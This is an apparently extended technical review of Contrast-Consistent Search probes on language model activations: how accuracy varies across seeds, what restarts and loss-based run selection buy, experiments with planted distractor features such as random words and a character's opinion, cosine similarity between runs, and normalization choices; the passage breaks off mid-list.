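Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes for each combination of prompt, dataset and language model, and report results for all of them. They mostly plot the distribution of results, so they give few exact figures to compare with Schouten and Bloem's. Their best-known results involve prompts with an added distraction, where CCS runs sometimes split into two groups, but each experiment also includes an ordinary prompt.

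CCS accuracy varies somewhat between runs even when the prompts contain no planted distraction. With such ordinary prompts and Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, CCS classified IMDb reviews with high accuracy but was less accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about text passages. At layer 30, which was used for the main results, clustering methods performed well and varied less between seeds than CCS did.

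A smaller model, T5-11B, gave worse results. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a text, every unsupervised method scored close to chance, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task. In a version where half of the texts were about companies, CCS scored about 60% on the other texts and much better on the company texts. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. The clustering methods gave similar results, but these varied less between seeds and split less clearly into two groups.

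Training on several differently worded prompts did not reliably help. On IMDb with Chinchilla, a single prompt gave slightly higher accuracy and less variation across seeds than multiple prompts.

### Published figures that hide the variation

Most papers that use CCS do not show how much accuracy differs between single runs. For example, the main table by Burns and colleagues lists UnifiedQA's result as 82.1 (2.7), where 2.7 is the spread across prompts, not seeds. The nine runs discarded under the ten-run rule do not appear in the table.

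Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to test whether 16 language models distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. They trained ten runs of 1,500 epochs each and averaged the results. The main text does not report how much the runs varied, and its confidence intervals describe differences between layers and models. An average alone hides a split into two groups even more than a mean with a standard deviation does. If five runs score 90% and five score 50%, the average is 70%, although no run scored close to that.

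*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67.0 ± 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 63.0 ± 0.001 on TruthfulQA. If these are percentages, the variation is implausibly small, since changing one answer among 1,000 test questions moves the accuracy by 0.1 points. The error may instead be a fraction, equal to 0.1 points. Even then, it would not show that single runs are stable, because the experiment used the original hyperparameters, which may include selecting the best of ten runs. The accuracies are also the highest across all layers.

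### What an untrained probe scores

A failed run can score much higher than the 50% expected by chance. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested CCS's random starting vectors as probes, without any training, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better sign for each probe raises the average, but not to 75% unless the activations strongly separate true from false texts.

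A simple model shows how strong the separation has to be. Suppose the difference between the two activations in a pair has two parts. One has the same length for every question and a sign that depends on the correct answer. The other is random noise spread evenly over a large number of dimensions. If κ is the length of the truth part divided by the typical length of the noise, an untrained probe scored with the better sign has an average accuracy of

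½ + arctan(κ) / π

At κ = 1, where the truth part makes up half of the squared length of the difference, the average accuracy is exactly 75%. If the truth part is only a tenth as long as the noise, the average falls to about 53%.

The accuracy of untrained probes also varies greatly. At κ = 1, the model predicts accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so one untrained probe in four would score above 87.5%. A single good run among many is therefore weak evidence that training helped. Strong evidence would require the whole distribution of trained runs to be better than that of untrained ones.

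Burns replied that the high baseline is further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent in the activations. He doubted the baseline would be as high for most models and datasets, and recalled a narrow test of his own in which random directions scored close to chance. He also objected to the claim that CCS beats the baseline only modestly, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. Roger had tested only UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so his figure is best read as applying to easy cases.

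*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* includes a larger baseline of ten million random probes. The researchers chose each probe's sign using labeled examples from the training distribution, then tested it on a different kind of question, so the sign did not depend on the test labels. They concluded that directions with reasonable discriminating power are fairly common. However, the probes were applied at the end of the question with no answer attached, so the result is not a direct baseline for CCS.

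### What restarts buy

If a share q of runs finds the good solution, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one run in five succeeds, ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success, and reaching 95% takes 14 runs. If only one run in 20 succeeds, the chance with ten runs is 40%, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs.

Whether the rule then selects a good run depends on the loss. The table shows how often it does under three assumptions, each with ten runs.

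| Share of good runs | Good runs have the lowest loss | Loss is unrelated to accuracy | Good runs have the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | almost never |
| 20% | 89% | 20% | almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost always | 90% | 35% |

If the loss is unrelated to accuracy, choosing the run with the lowest loss out of ten is no better than training once. If a wrong solution has a lower loss than the right one, choosing this way makes the result worse on average. A method that finds the right solution in nine runs out of ten would then succeed only about a third of the time, because all ten runs would have to find it.

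Restarts also leave some variation between published results, even if the loss ranks the runs perfectly. Suppose one run in five succeeds and two teams each keep the best of ten. Each team has about an 89% chance of reporting a good probe, so the chance that only one of them does is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 19%.

On SNLI, where about half of the runs seem to fail, ten restarts would almost always include a good one. On COPA, if one run in 30 reaches 68% accuracy, ten restarts have only a 29% chance of including such a run.

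For comparison, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the effect of trying 100 seeds for classifiers for which correct labels are available. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss on held-out examples, instead of the median seed, reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average (median 0.003). Changing the probe design had a much larger effect. A linear probe on averaged activations had a test loss of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for the best design. The researchers still recommend trying several seeds, because individual seeds can differ substantially. However, a low validation loss computed with labels means that the probe gives high probabilities to correct answers, which a low CCS loss does not guarantee.

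### Whether a low loss predicts high accuracy

The evidence on whether a lower CCS loss indicates higher accuracy is indirect and mixed. Burns and colleagues had to choose between activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, and its decoder, which produces the answer. They chose the encoder because it generally gave a lower CCS loss. The encoder was also slightly more accurate, at 82.1% compared with 81.0% for the decoder. When they added a misleading introduction to the questions, the figures were 83.8% and 73.5%. This result supports using the loss to choose, but it compares two sets of activations rather than different runs on the same set.

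*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* casts doubt on using test loss to judge a probe's accuracy, because some of its probes were accurate despite a test loss above 0.20. Roger attributes this to probes that were often confident and inconsistent, for example calling both answers to a question true, but were usually more confident about the correct answer, which is enough for a correct prediction. Training without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the test loss much worse but reduced accuracy only somewhat.

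In Schouten and Bloem's single-term experiments, probes trained only for consistency were inaccurate even on easy datasets, so a low consistency loss by itself is weak evidence of accuracy. The total loss may be more informative, but it also includes a term that rewards any prominent feature.

The ten-run rule relies on the more accurate of several runs on the same data also having the lower loss. SNLI would be a good test. If the runs near 49% accuracy had a clearly higher training loss than those near 86%, keeping the lowest-loss run would remove most of the variation. Schouten and Bloem report the accuracies of their 30 runs but not the losses.

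## Experiments that plant a second feature

A run with accuracy near 50% may have found nothing, or it may have found a clear pattern unrelated to the correct answers. To tell these cases apart, Farquhar and colleagues planted a second feature in the prompts, such as a random word or another person's opinion. They knew which version each prompt contained, so they could score every probe against both the correct answers and the planted feature.

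They used Chinchilla 70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. For each test, they compared a default prompt with a modified one and again reported all 50 runs.

Each probe starts with a bias of zero and random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of coordinates in the activations. For Chinchilla, m is 8,192, so a typical starting weight is about 0.011. Each run lasts 1,000 full-batch steps, with the symmetric loss and no weight decay. At Chinchilla's learning rate of 0.001, AdamW can move each weight by roughly 1 in total, far more than its typical starting size. Steps that are too small are therefore unlikely to explain differences between runs.

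### A random word at the end

The default prompt for IMDb shows a film review and ends with a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair get the same word.

On Chinchilla, this addition reduced CCS's accuracy on sentiment from a high level to chance. Many runs separated the planted words, "Banana" and "Shed", with 100% accuracy, while others did not. Overfitting cannot explain the perfect scores, because a probe that had memorized an arbitrary split would match the words on only about half of the questions.

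It is less clear what the other runs found. Their accuracy on sentiment was at chance, so they did not find sentiment. They may have found a third feature, such as one that puts positive "Banana" reviews and negative "Shed" reviews in the same group. A probe that found this feature would score 50% on both measures. Or the runs may have stopped at a poor optimum. Comparing the losses of the two groups of runs would help to decide, but Farquhar and colleagues report only accuracies.

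The result is cleaner on DBpedia, where each prompt offers two possible topics for a text and the contrast pair ends in "1" or "2". With the random words added, some CCS runs on Chinchilla found the correct topic and others found the planted word. The differences between paired activations vary most along a direction that separates examples by correct choice, and second most along one that separates them by planted word. CRC-TPC always uses the direction of greatest variance, so it did well on the topic.

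T5-11B's results were similar to Chinchilla's on IMDb and BoolQ, but with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, though some of its CCS runs still produced probes that detected them.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows how the fraction of random starts that lead to each feature should depend on the features' relative strength. The ridge between the two minima lies where the features' contributions to the score cancel. If the weaker feature has r times the strength of the stronger one, a fraction arctan(r)/90° of random starts lead to the weaker feature.

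| Relative strength of the weaker feature | Share of runs that find it | Expected number in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 3 |

Runs should therefore split between the two features if they are about equally strong, and nearly all runs should find the same feature if one is much stronger. Real activations contain noise and more than two features, so the predicted shares are only a rough guide.

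### An opinion that the prompt implies

Another DBpedia test plants an attitude instead of a word. The prompt introduces Alice, who answers questions about the topics of texts, and includes three examples of her answers. In the default version, all her answers are correct. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt gives her dislike of capitalism as the reason. A new text follows, and Alice answers "Choice 1" in one half of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

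Half of the texts in this test are about companies, so Alice's expected answer matches the correct one on half of the questions. The two features are therefore unrelated over the whole dataset, like u and v in the two-coordinate example. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other topics. A probe that follows Alice should then be accurate on those topics and wrong on nearly every company text.

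Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched Alice's answers on the company texts, and the rest mostly gave the correct topic. Accuracy on the other topics was fairly high, so the probes that matched Alice had not failed to learn the task. This split is the strongest evidence that the starting vector can decide which of two real features CCS finds.

This discovery depended on the scoring method. If the researchers had scored all questions together, a probe that perfectly predicted Alice's answers would have had an accuracy of about 50% and looked like a failed run. The runs near 49% on SNLI could in principle be similar, with probes that consistently predict the answers to some other question.

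The probes that follow Alice may also not be wrong. The tested text is a claim about what Alice says, and given the examples, she probably says the wrong topic. A probe that follows her could therefore be tracking whether the sentence is true as written, while one that gives the correct topic tracks the answer the researchers had in mind. This does not weaken the evidence about starting vectors, but the result is a poor example of a probe that selects falsehood over truth.

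### An opinion stated outright

In the explicit version, the prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it includes a statement that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" comes next, and the prompt ends with an answer in the first person.

On Chinchilla, the runs no longer divided. CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. A plot of the activations shows two large groups, one for each opinion, with smaller subgroups for the sentiment. The activations still encode the sentiment, but the planted opinion is much more prominent.

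The runs agree here, but on an answer unrelated to the review. Their agreement shows that one feature dominates, but not that this feature is truth. A researcher who knew only that 50 runs gave the same answers might take this as a sign that CCS had found the language model's representation of truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how often the prompt states the opinion, from zero to seven times. Probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B followed the opinion after one mention. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL needed more repetition, and with five mentions the CCS runs on this model were still more divided than those on the other models. Repetition seems to make the opinion gradually more prominent, which fits the idea that runs divide when the two features are about equally strong.

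### Can a probe for "Banana" have a low loss?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted in an online discussion that the random-word result was possible, because a probe that responds only to the planted word has a high consistency loss and training should avoid such a probe.

Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the probe combines the planted word with the answer. As in the first theorem, it gives a high probability to "positive" when the word is "Banana" and to "negative" when the word is "Shed". This requires the activations to have a direction for this combination.

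Marks found this implausible, because such a combination has no obvious use in a language model, and tested it. He took statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then used labels to train linear probes on activations from Llama 2 13B. The probes could classify almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This still worked after he subtracted the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with its two groups.

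A version with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave similar results. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy on the combination of "Alice:" and "not" did not exceed 75%, which a probe can reach without any direction for the combination. So the learned weights matter, and Marks concluded that he had been wrong.

His tests also showed that the combination was much less prominent than its two parts. But the two parts largely drop out of the normalized differences between paired activations, so CCS could still find even a fairly weak combination instead of truth.

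### Opinion or repeated word?

Farquhar and colleagues point out another possible explanation of the explicit-opinion result. The probe may detect only whether the final answer repeats the word for Alice's opinion. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" repeats the word and the other text does not. A probe for repetition would predict her opinion perfectly without any representation of what she believes.

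This reading might also explain why the opinion dominates more than the random words do. Knowing whether a word has occurred before helps predict text, so training may lead a language model to represent that feature strongly. The pairing of "positive" with "Banana" doesn't help prediction in a comparable way. The experiments do not test this explanation, but the conclusion about runs would still hold if it were true, because a repeated word can be a dominant feature just as an opinion can.

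### Smaller models give a different pattern

Laurito and colleagues repeated the three tests, again with 50 probes each. Their main model was Mistral 7B, with activations from layer 24, and they tested the probes on questions held out from training.

| Planted feature | CCS runs on Chinchilla 70B | CCS runs on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Many follow the word, the others neither the word nor the sentiment | All follow the word |
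| Explicit opinion | They generally follow Alice | Most are near chance on sentiment, but only a few follow Alice |
| Implicit opinion | Almost half follow Alice on company texts | Most give the correct topic, and none follow Alice |

When the prompts contain a random word, different runs find different features on Chinchilla, but most runs on Mistral find the random word. Chinchilla is the only model on which most runs find the explicit opinion. Agreement between runs therefore depends on the language model and layer as well as the prompt. On the other models that Laurito and colleagues tested, the explicit opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than in the original experiment.

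The failure to reproduce the implicit-opinion result is more serious, because that result is the best example of runs dividing between two meaningful features. The researchers also failed to reproduce it on two other small models. They suspect that the models are too small, and that Alice's attitude is not prominent enough in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Mistral's answers complicate this explanation. On company texts, the model chose the correct topic 96% of the time with the default prompt but only 39% with the modified one. Alice's attitude clearly affected what the model wrote, even though no CCS probe tracked it. The relevant information may appear only after layer 24, or it may be present at that layer in a weaker form. The division found on Chinchilla comes from one large model, so the experiment would be worth repeating on other models of that size.

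### How much artificial prompts can show

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets do not have "Banana" or "Shed" after every question, but argue that real data can contain subtler patterns that nobody has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". They tried to find a natural example by building a dataset of claims connected with mistaken political beliefs, hoping to show that CCS finds the beliefs of particular groups. They did not succeed, obtaining mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

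Laurito and colleagues tested a somewhat more natural change by varying the instructions in the prompt. They ran CCS on Mistral 7B with CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. Average accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with added instructions to read each claim literally and avoid common myths, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. The runs also varied slightly more with the plain prompt. On TruthfulQA, results varied so much with all three prompts that the researchers drew no conclusion. Ordinary wording can thus affect both accuracy and stability, but these tests do not identify what the less accurate runs had found.

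Planted features are also easier to detect than many natural ones would be. The researchers assigned them independently of the correct answer, so a probe that follows the planted feature is right only half the time. A natural feature such as "true and widely believed" might agree with the truth on 90% of questions. If some runs found this feature and others found truth, their accuracy would differ by only ten percentage points, and on a dataset without controversial claims it might not differ at all.

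### Failures on plain sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS without planting a second feature. They used LLaMA 30B and paired simple statements about science and companies with their negations. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy varied from 50% to 57% across training runs.

Some nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had learned to detect negation. One trained on the language model's last layer gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. About half of the plain sentences were true, so this rule was right about half of the time. Subtracting the group means did not prevent this, because a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups. The probe trained on layer 52 reached a low loss in some other way and was no more accurate.

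The linear probes are more relevant to the standard method. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that they had an accuracy of 53% to 56% and a loss of 0.002 to 0.004. It attributes the detection of negation only to the neural networks, which makes sense because no linear probe can separate two groups with identical means.

What the linear probes found instead is unknown, and it may not be a real feature. The companies data contained 550 negated statements, so it had at most 550 pairs of a statement and its negation. A linear probe can generally fit any split of 550 pairs if the activations have at least 1,098 dimensions, and LLaMA 30B's have 6,656. If the reported losses come from the training questions, memorization would be enough to explain them.

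Every run in these failures was close to chance, so the runs did not divide into some that found the truth and others that missed it, as they did with the planted features. The range of seven points may have several causes, because Levinstein and Herrmann varied the method and the training settings and give no results by seed.

The choice of layer may have contributed. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, whereas all 30 of Schouten and Bloem's runs reached at least 99% on short factual claims using a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Part of the difficulty is also not specific to CCS, because the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained with labels, using only sentences without negation, scored just 37% to 41% on negated scientific facts.

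## Whether different runs find the same direction

When researchers plant a feature in the data, they can check whether a run has found it. On ordinary data, nobody knows in advance what a run might find instead of truth, but researchers can still compare the directions of different runs without labels.

### Ten seeds on a single dataset

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained CCS with ten seeds on one dataset at a time and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity. He concluded that CCS always finds "roughly the same direction", at least on datasets where it is accurate. These were the UnifiedQA datasets and, for GPT-J, IMDb. He added that a similarity of 0.4 is quite large in 1,024 dimensions (UnifiedQA) or 4,096 (GPT-J).

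A cosine similarity of 0.4 is large compared with chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.031 for UnifiedQA and 0.016 for GPT-J, so 0.4 is about 13 standard deviations above chance for UnifiedQA and 26 for GPT-J.

But a cosine similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 16% of its squared length, so describing two such probes as "roughly the same direction" would overstate their similarity.

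### Measured similarities on five datasets

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* reports exact cosine similarities, most of them well above 0.4. The researchers used a smaller version of UnifiedQA, DeBERTa, which only encodes text, and GPT-Neo, which only generates it. They trained on 600 questions per dataset and tested on the rest. Each cell below shows CCS's accuracy in percent, followed by its average cosine similarity to 20 CCS probes. AG News is a set of news articles to classify by topic.

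| Dataset | UnifiedQA encoder | UnifiedQA decoder | DeBERTa | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92 / 0.93 | 93 / 0.99 | 96 / 0.94 | 62 / 0.63 |
| Amazon | 94 / 0.96 | 94 / 0.84 | 95 / 0.95 | 60 / 0.30 |
| BoolQ | 52 / 0.81 | 98 / 0.99 | 66 / 0.78 | 51 / 0.65 |
| AG News | 53 / 0.51 | 59 / 0.59 | 50 / 0.70 | 53 / 0.36 |
| RTE | 52 / 0.97 | 72 / 0.99 | 81 / 0.95 | 51 / 0.70 |

In the eight cases with an accuracy of at least 80%, the similarity averages 0.94 and never falls below 0.84. In the other twelve, it averages 0.67. This supports Roger's conclusion better than a similarity of 0.4 would.

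High similarity between runs does not guarantee high accuracy. On RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, CCS reliably finds nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.97, but its accuracy is 52%, which is close to chance.

The researchers kept the best of ten runs for the other loss functions in the study. If they did the same for CCS, single runs may be less alike than the table suggests. For AG News with the UnifiedQA decoder, the published accuracy and similarity are both exactly 0.5924, so one of them is probably a copying error. Even the similarities to random probes are all positive, which suggests that the researchers took absolute values, so sign flips are unlikely to have lowered the averages.

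An average similarity of about 0.5 could mean that every pair of runs is 60 degrees apart, or that half the runs share one direction and the other half share a perpendicular one. Only the similarities of individual pairs would distinguish these cases.

### Why random directions are a weak comparison

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* also uses random directions as a reference, and puts the probability that two of them reach a similarity of 0.63 in 1,024 dimensions at about 10⁻²³⁷. A direct calculation gives about 10⁻¹¹⁴. Either number shows only that the probes have something in common.

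Probes from different runs would have something in common even if they had not found truth, because all runs train on the same activations. These activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the confidence loss pulls every probe toward them. Schouten and Bloem measured this effect on IMDb. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with only the consistency loss lay almost entirely outside the high-variance directions, and probes trained with both losses, as in full CCS, fell in between.

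*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that activations from Llama 3.3 70B have an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100, although they have 8,192 coordinates. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in a 100-dimensional space and about 0.32 in a ten-dimensional space, so a similarity of 0.4 is much less remarkable there than it would be in 8,192 dimensions.

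Runs that fail at the task are a more realistic baseline. In the nine cases in the table with accuracy below 60%, the average similarity is 0.62, and seven have a similarity above 0.4. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore not evidence that the runs have found truth.

Cosine similarity can also make probes look more different than they are, because of the parts left over from their random starting vectors. If the leftover part makes up a share s of the squared length of each probe, and the two leftover parts are unrelated, then

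measured similarity = (1 − s) × similarity of the learned parts

With s = 0.6, two probes that have learned exactly the same thing have a similarity of only 0.4.

Ying and colleagues use a measure that gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary:

cos_Σ(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts.

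Ying and colleagues trained supervised probes on different types of truth, such as empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and tested each probe on the other types. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. They did not compare probes trained from different seeds, but the measure would suit CCS if Σ described the differences between paired activations, since a CCS probe's answers depend only on those differences.

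### Many boundaries can give the same answers

In another experiment, described in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger forced each new probe to be perpendicular to all earlier ones and still found 20 accurate probes. Burns's best guess was that this happened because many planes can divide two well-separated clusters. The experiment did not test where unconstrained runs end up.

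His argument applies to reseeded runs too, and a simple model shows how much it depends on the clusters being well separated. Suppose the differences between paired activations form two round clusters, one for questions whose answer is "Yes" and one for those whose answer is "No". Their centers lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. Two probes each point partly along the line between the centers, and their remaining components are unrelated, so their cosine similarity is 0.4. The table gives the distance from the origin to each center in standard deviations of a cluster.

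| Distance to each center | Accuracy of the best probe | Accuracy of each of the two probes | Questions on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 29% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 15% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% | 5% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Two probes with a similarity of 0.4 may disagree on more than a quarter of the questions or on almost none. Burns's argument works when the clusters are far apart but is weaker on the difficult datasets where CCS accuracy varies most.

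Burns and colleagues found that true and false examples are often well clustered in the space of these differences. In a test on BoolQ with a small T5 model, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the plane where a CCS probe outputs 0.5 does not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. This does not contradict Burns and colleagues, because the differences can be well clustered even if the single activations are not.

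In the same study, two different directions gave similar answers. On IMDb with DeBERTa, CCS and the top principal component were both about 95% accurate, so they must have agreed on at least about 90% of the questions, although the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.06.

### Removing the difference between the means

Roger also looked for a single direction that contains everything a linear probe can use. With the correct labels, he computed the mean activation of the true texts minus that of the false texts, δ. He then removed this direction from every activation x:

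x′ = x − (x · δ / |δ|²) δ

Afterward, the true and false texts have the same mean, so no linear probe can give them different average scores. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels. Removing the direction of a CCS probe instead had almost no effect. For UnifiedQA and a probe trained on all datasets together, accuracy fell from 92% to 91%.

Roger concluded that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth and that CCS does not find it. Burns thought the result suggested there is functionally only one truth-like feature. Two round clusters would produce this pattern. In the model above, with a distance of 3, removing the direction of one of the two probes lowers the best possible accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.0%, while removing the direction of the line between the centers makes the clusters impossible to tell apart.

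Roger also took the result to mean that the data are not intrinsically redundant. Alex Mennen, a commenter, disagreed and gave a counterexample in which activations have 100 coordinates, each equal to the same signal X plus a tiny amount of independent noise. Any one coordinate is enough to recover X, so 100 perpendicular directions all work. Yet subtracting the average of the coordinates from each of them removes X completely.

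Mennen also explained that removing all linear information about a probe's score θ · x requires removing the direction Σθ, not θ. In his example, Σθ is almost exactly (1, 1, …, 1) whichever coordinate the probe uses. Comparing Σθ between runs would therefore show that they had found the same signal, while comparing θ would not.

Burns suggested a similar step to get a better direction, in which the examples are split into two groups by a probe's predictions and one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. If two runs split the examples identically, this difference is the same for both, however far apart their original directions are. For normally distributed data, it points along Σθ, where Σ is the data's covariance matrix and θ is the probe's direction.

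However, the ablation cannot determine how many features CCS might find. Another commenter got the same result with artificial data in which two coordinates each carried information about the label, and suggested that it may reflect linear algebra more than language models. Roger agreed that it is not specific to neural networks, but noted that it can fail if outliers distort the means.

The ablation also tests only for truth. In the earlier two-coordinate example, u follows the correct answer and v follows an unrelated property. The difference between the means lies along u, so removing it leaves v unchanged. CCS would then find v with a very low loss and an accuracy of 50%. The fall to chance accuracy therefore does not rule out that some runs found other features before the ablation.

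### Probes trained with labels

Two runs can find directions with low cosine similarity even when the training loss has only one minimum, if the runs use different examples. For instance, logistic regression with a penalty on the length of the weight vector has exactly one best solution for a given dataset. Once training has converged, the starting vector does not affect the direction, but changing the examples still can.

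Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this effect for probes that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes in images, from randomly drawn examples. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that the variance of the weight vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, text and other data agreed with this result.

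Probes trained on few examples can differ greatly in direction. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic responses from a small Gemma model, each on a different set of 500 examples. The cosine similarity between the probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. Probes of this kind still separated toxic from harmless responses well, and held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.957 even after ordinary fine-tuning of the language model.

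Wehner and Fritz used penalized logistic regression, which has only one minimum per dataset. Unless training stopped early, the variation must therefore come from the different examples, not from different local minima, which they name as one possible cause. Their result supports Burns's point that accurate probes can have very different directions. A CCS experiment that draws new questions for each seed would therefore probably find lower similarities than one that changes only the starting vector.

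### Comparing answers and errors

Shared errors on the same held-out questions show more clearly than overall agreement whether two probes have found the same split. Suppose each probe is 90% accurate on 400 questions, so each makes 40 errors. If the errors are independent, the probes share four of them (10%) and agree on 82% of the questions, on average. If both probes have found the same split, they share nearly all 40 errors and agree on almost every question.

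Some shared errors come from wrong labels or unusually difficult questions, which would also cause errors in probes that follow different features. A probe trained with labels could serve as a control. Errors that two CCS runs share but the control does not make are better evidence that the runs follow the same feature.

In 2023, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* proposed measuring agreement on individual questions as future work. No published study appears to have done so for CCS runs that differ only in their starting vector.

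The closest evidence comes from the implicit-opinion test by Farquhar and colleagues. On Chinchilla, the probes that matched Alice's opinion and those that matched the correct topic must give different answers on most company texts, so they are not just different boundaries between the same clusters.

On easy datasets, accuracy is high enough that different runs must give mostly the same answers. For BoolQ with the UnifiedQA decoder, two runs with the reported accuracy of 98% must agree on at least 95% of the questions. With DeBERTa, CCS has an accuracy of 66% on the same dataset and an average similarity of 0.78 between runs. Two probes with that accuracy could agree on anywhere from 32% to 100% of the questions, so neither number is enough to determine whether the runs found the same feature.

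## Normalization, token position and layer

Researchers must choose how to normalize the activations, which token to read and which layer to use before running CCS. Each choice can change the average accuracy, the spread between runs, or both, but many studies report only the average.

### What happens without mean subtraction

Subtracting the group means is meant to stop the probe from sorting texts by their last word. A made-up two-coordinate example shows how strongly the loss would favor this sorting without the subtraction. The first coordinate is +5 for every "Yes" text and −5 for every "No" text. The second is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and each answer is correct for half of the questions. The probe has b = 0 and a weight vector with a fixed length of 1.

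| Feature the probe follows | Loss without mean subtraction | Loss with mean subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Last word | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| Truth | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Without the subtraction, the last-word probe has a much lower loss than the truth probe. The truth probe is still a local minimum, and about 13% of random starting directions lead to it. Runs would therefore converge to different probes, and keeping the lowest-loss run of ten would almost always select a last-word probe. After the subtraction, the first coordinate is zero for every text, so truth is the only feature the probe can find.

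### One scale for all coordinates or one for each

Burns and colleagues divide all the activations in a group by a single number. This leaves the relative strength of the features unchanged, and a longer or shorter θ can compensate for the division. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation, and this can change which feature is strongest.

Suppose an unrelated feature contributes ±10 to one coordinate and truth contributes ±1 to another. With a single scale for both coordinates, the ratio stays at ten to one, and about 6% of random starts in this two-coordinate space lead to truth. With a separate scale for each coordinate, both features become ±1, and runs that nearly all led to the unrelated feature now split evenly between the two. The effect is probably smaller in real activations, where a feature is usually spread over many coordinates.

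No scale is obviously correct. Burns and colleagues point out that a network could stretch one direction and undo the change in the next layer, so the variance along a direction is weak evidence of its importance to the network. The Alignment Forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* omits scaling on the grounds that it does not affect CCS performance. None of these sources compares the spread between runs under the two kinds of scaling.

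### Normalizing each prompt separately

Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. both normalize each prompt wording separately. To see why, suppose two wordings are equally common, and the last word contributes +5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No" with the first wording, but only +1 and −1 with the second. Normalizing the wordings together would subtract the overall "Yes" mean of 3 from every "Yes" text, so the last word would still contribute +2 with the first wording and −2 with the second. The "No" texts would have the opposite values.

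A probe could use this remainder to answer "Yes" to every question in the first wording and "No" to every question in the second. Its answers would be consistent and confident but unrelated to the truth. Subtracting a separate mean for each wording removes the remainder.

### Cluster normalization

Prompt wordings are known in advance, but other groups in the data may not be. Laurito and colleagues therefore look for the groups automatically and normalize each one separately. Their method has four steps:

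1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The last word and truth push the two texts in opposite directions, so they should largely cancel. What the texts share, such as a planted word, remains.
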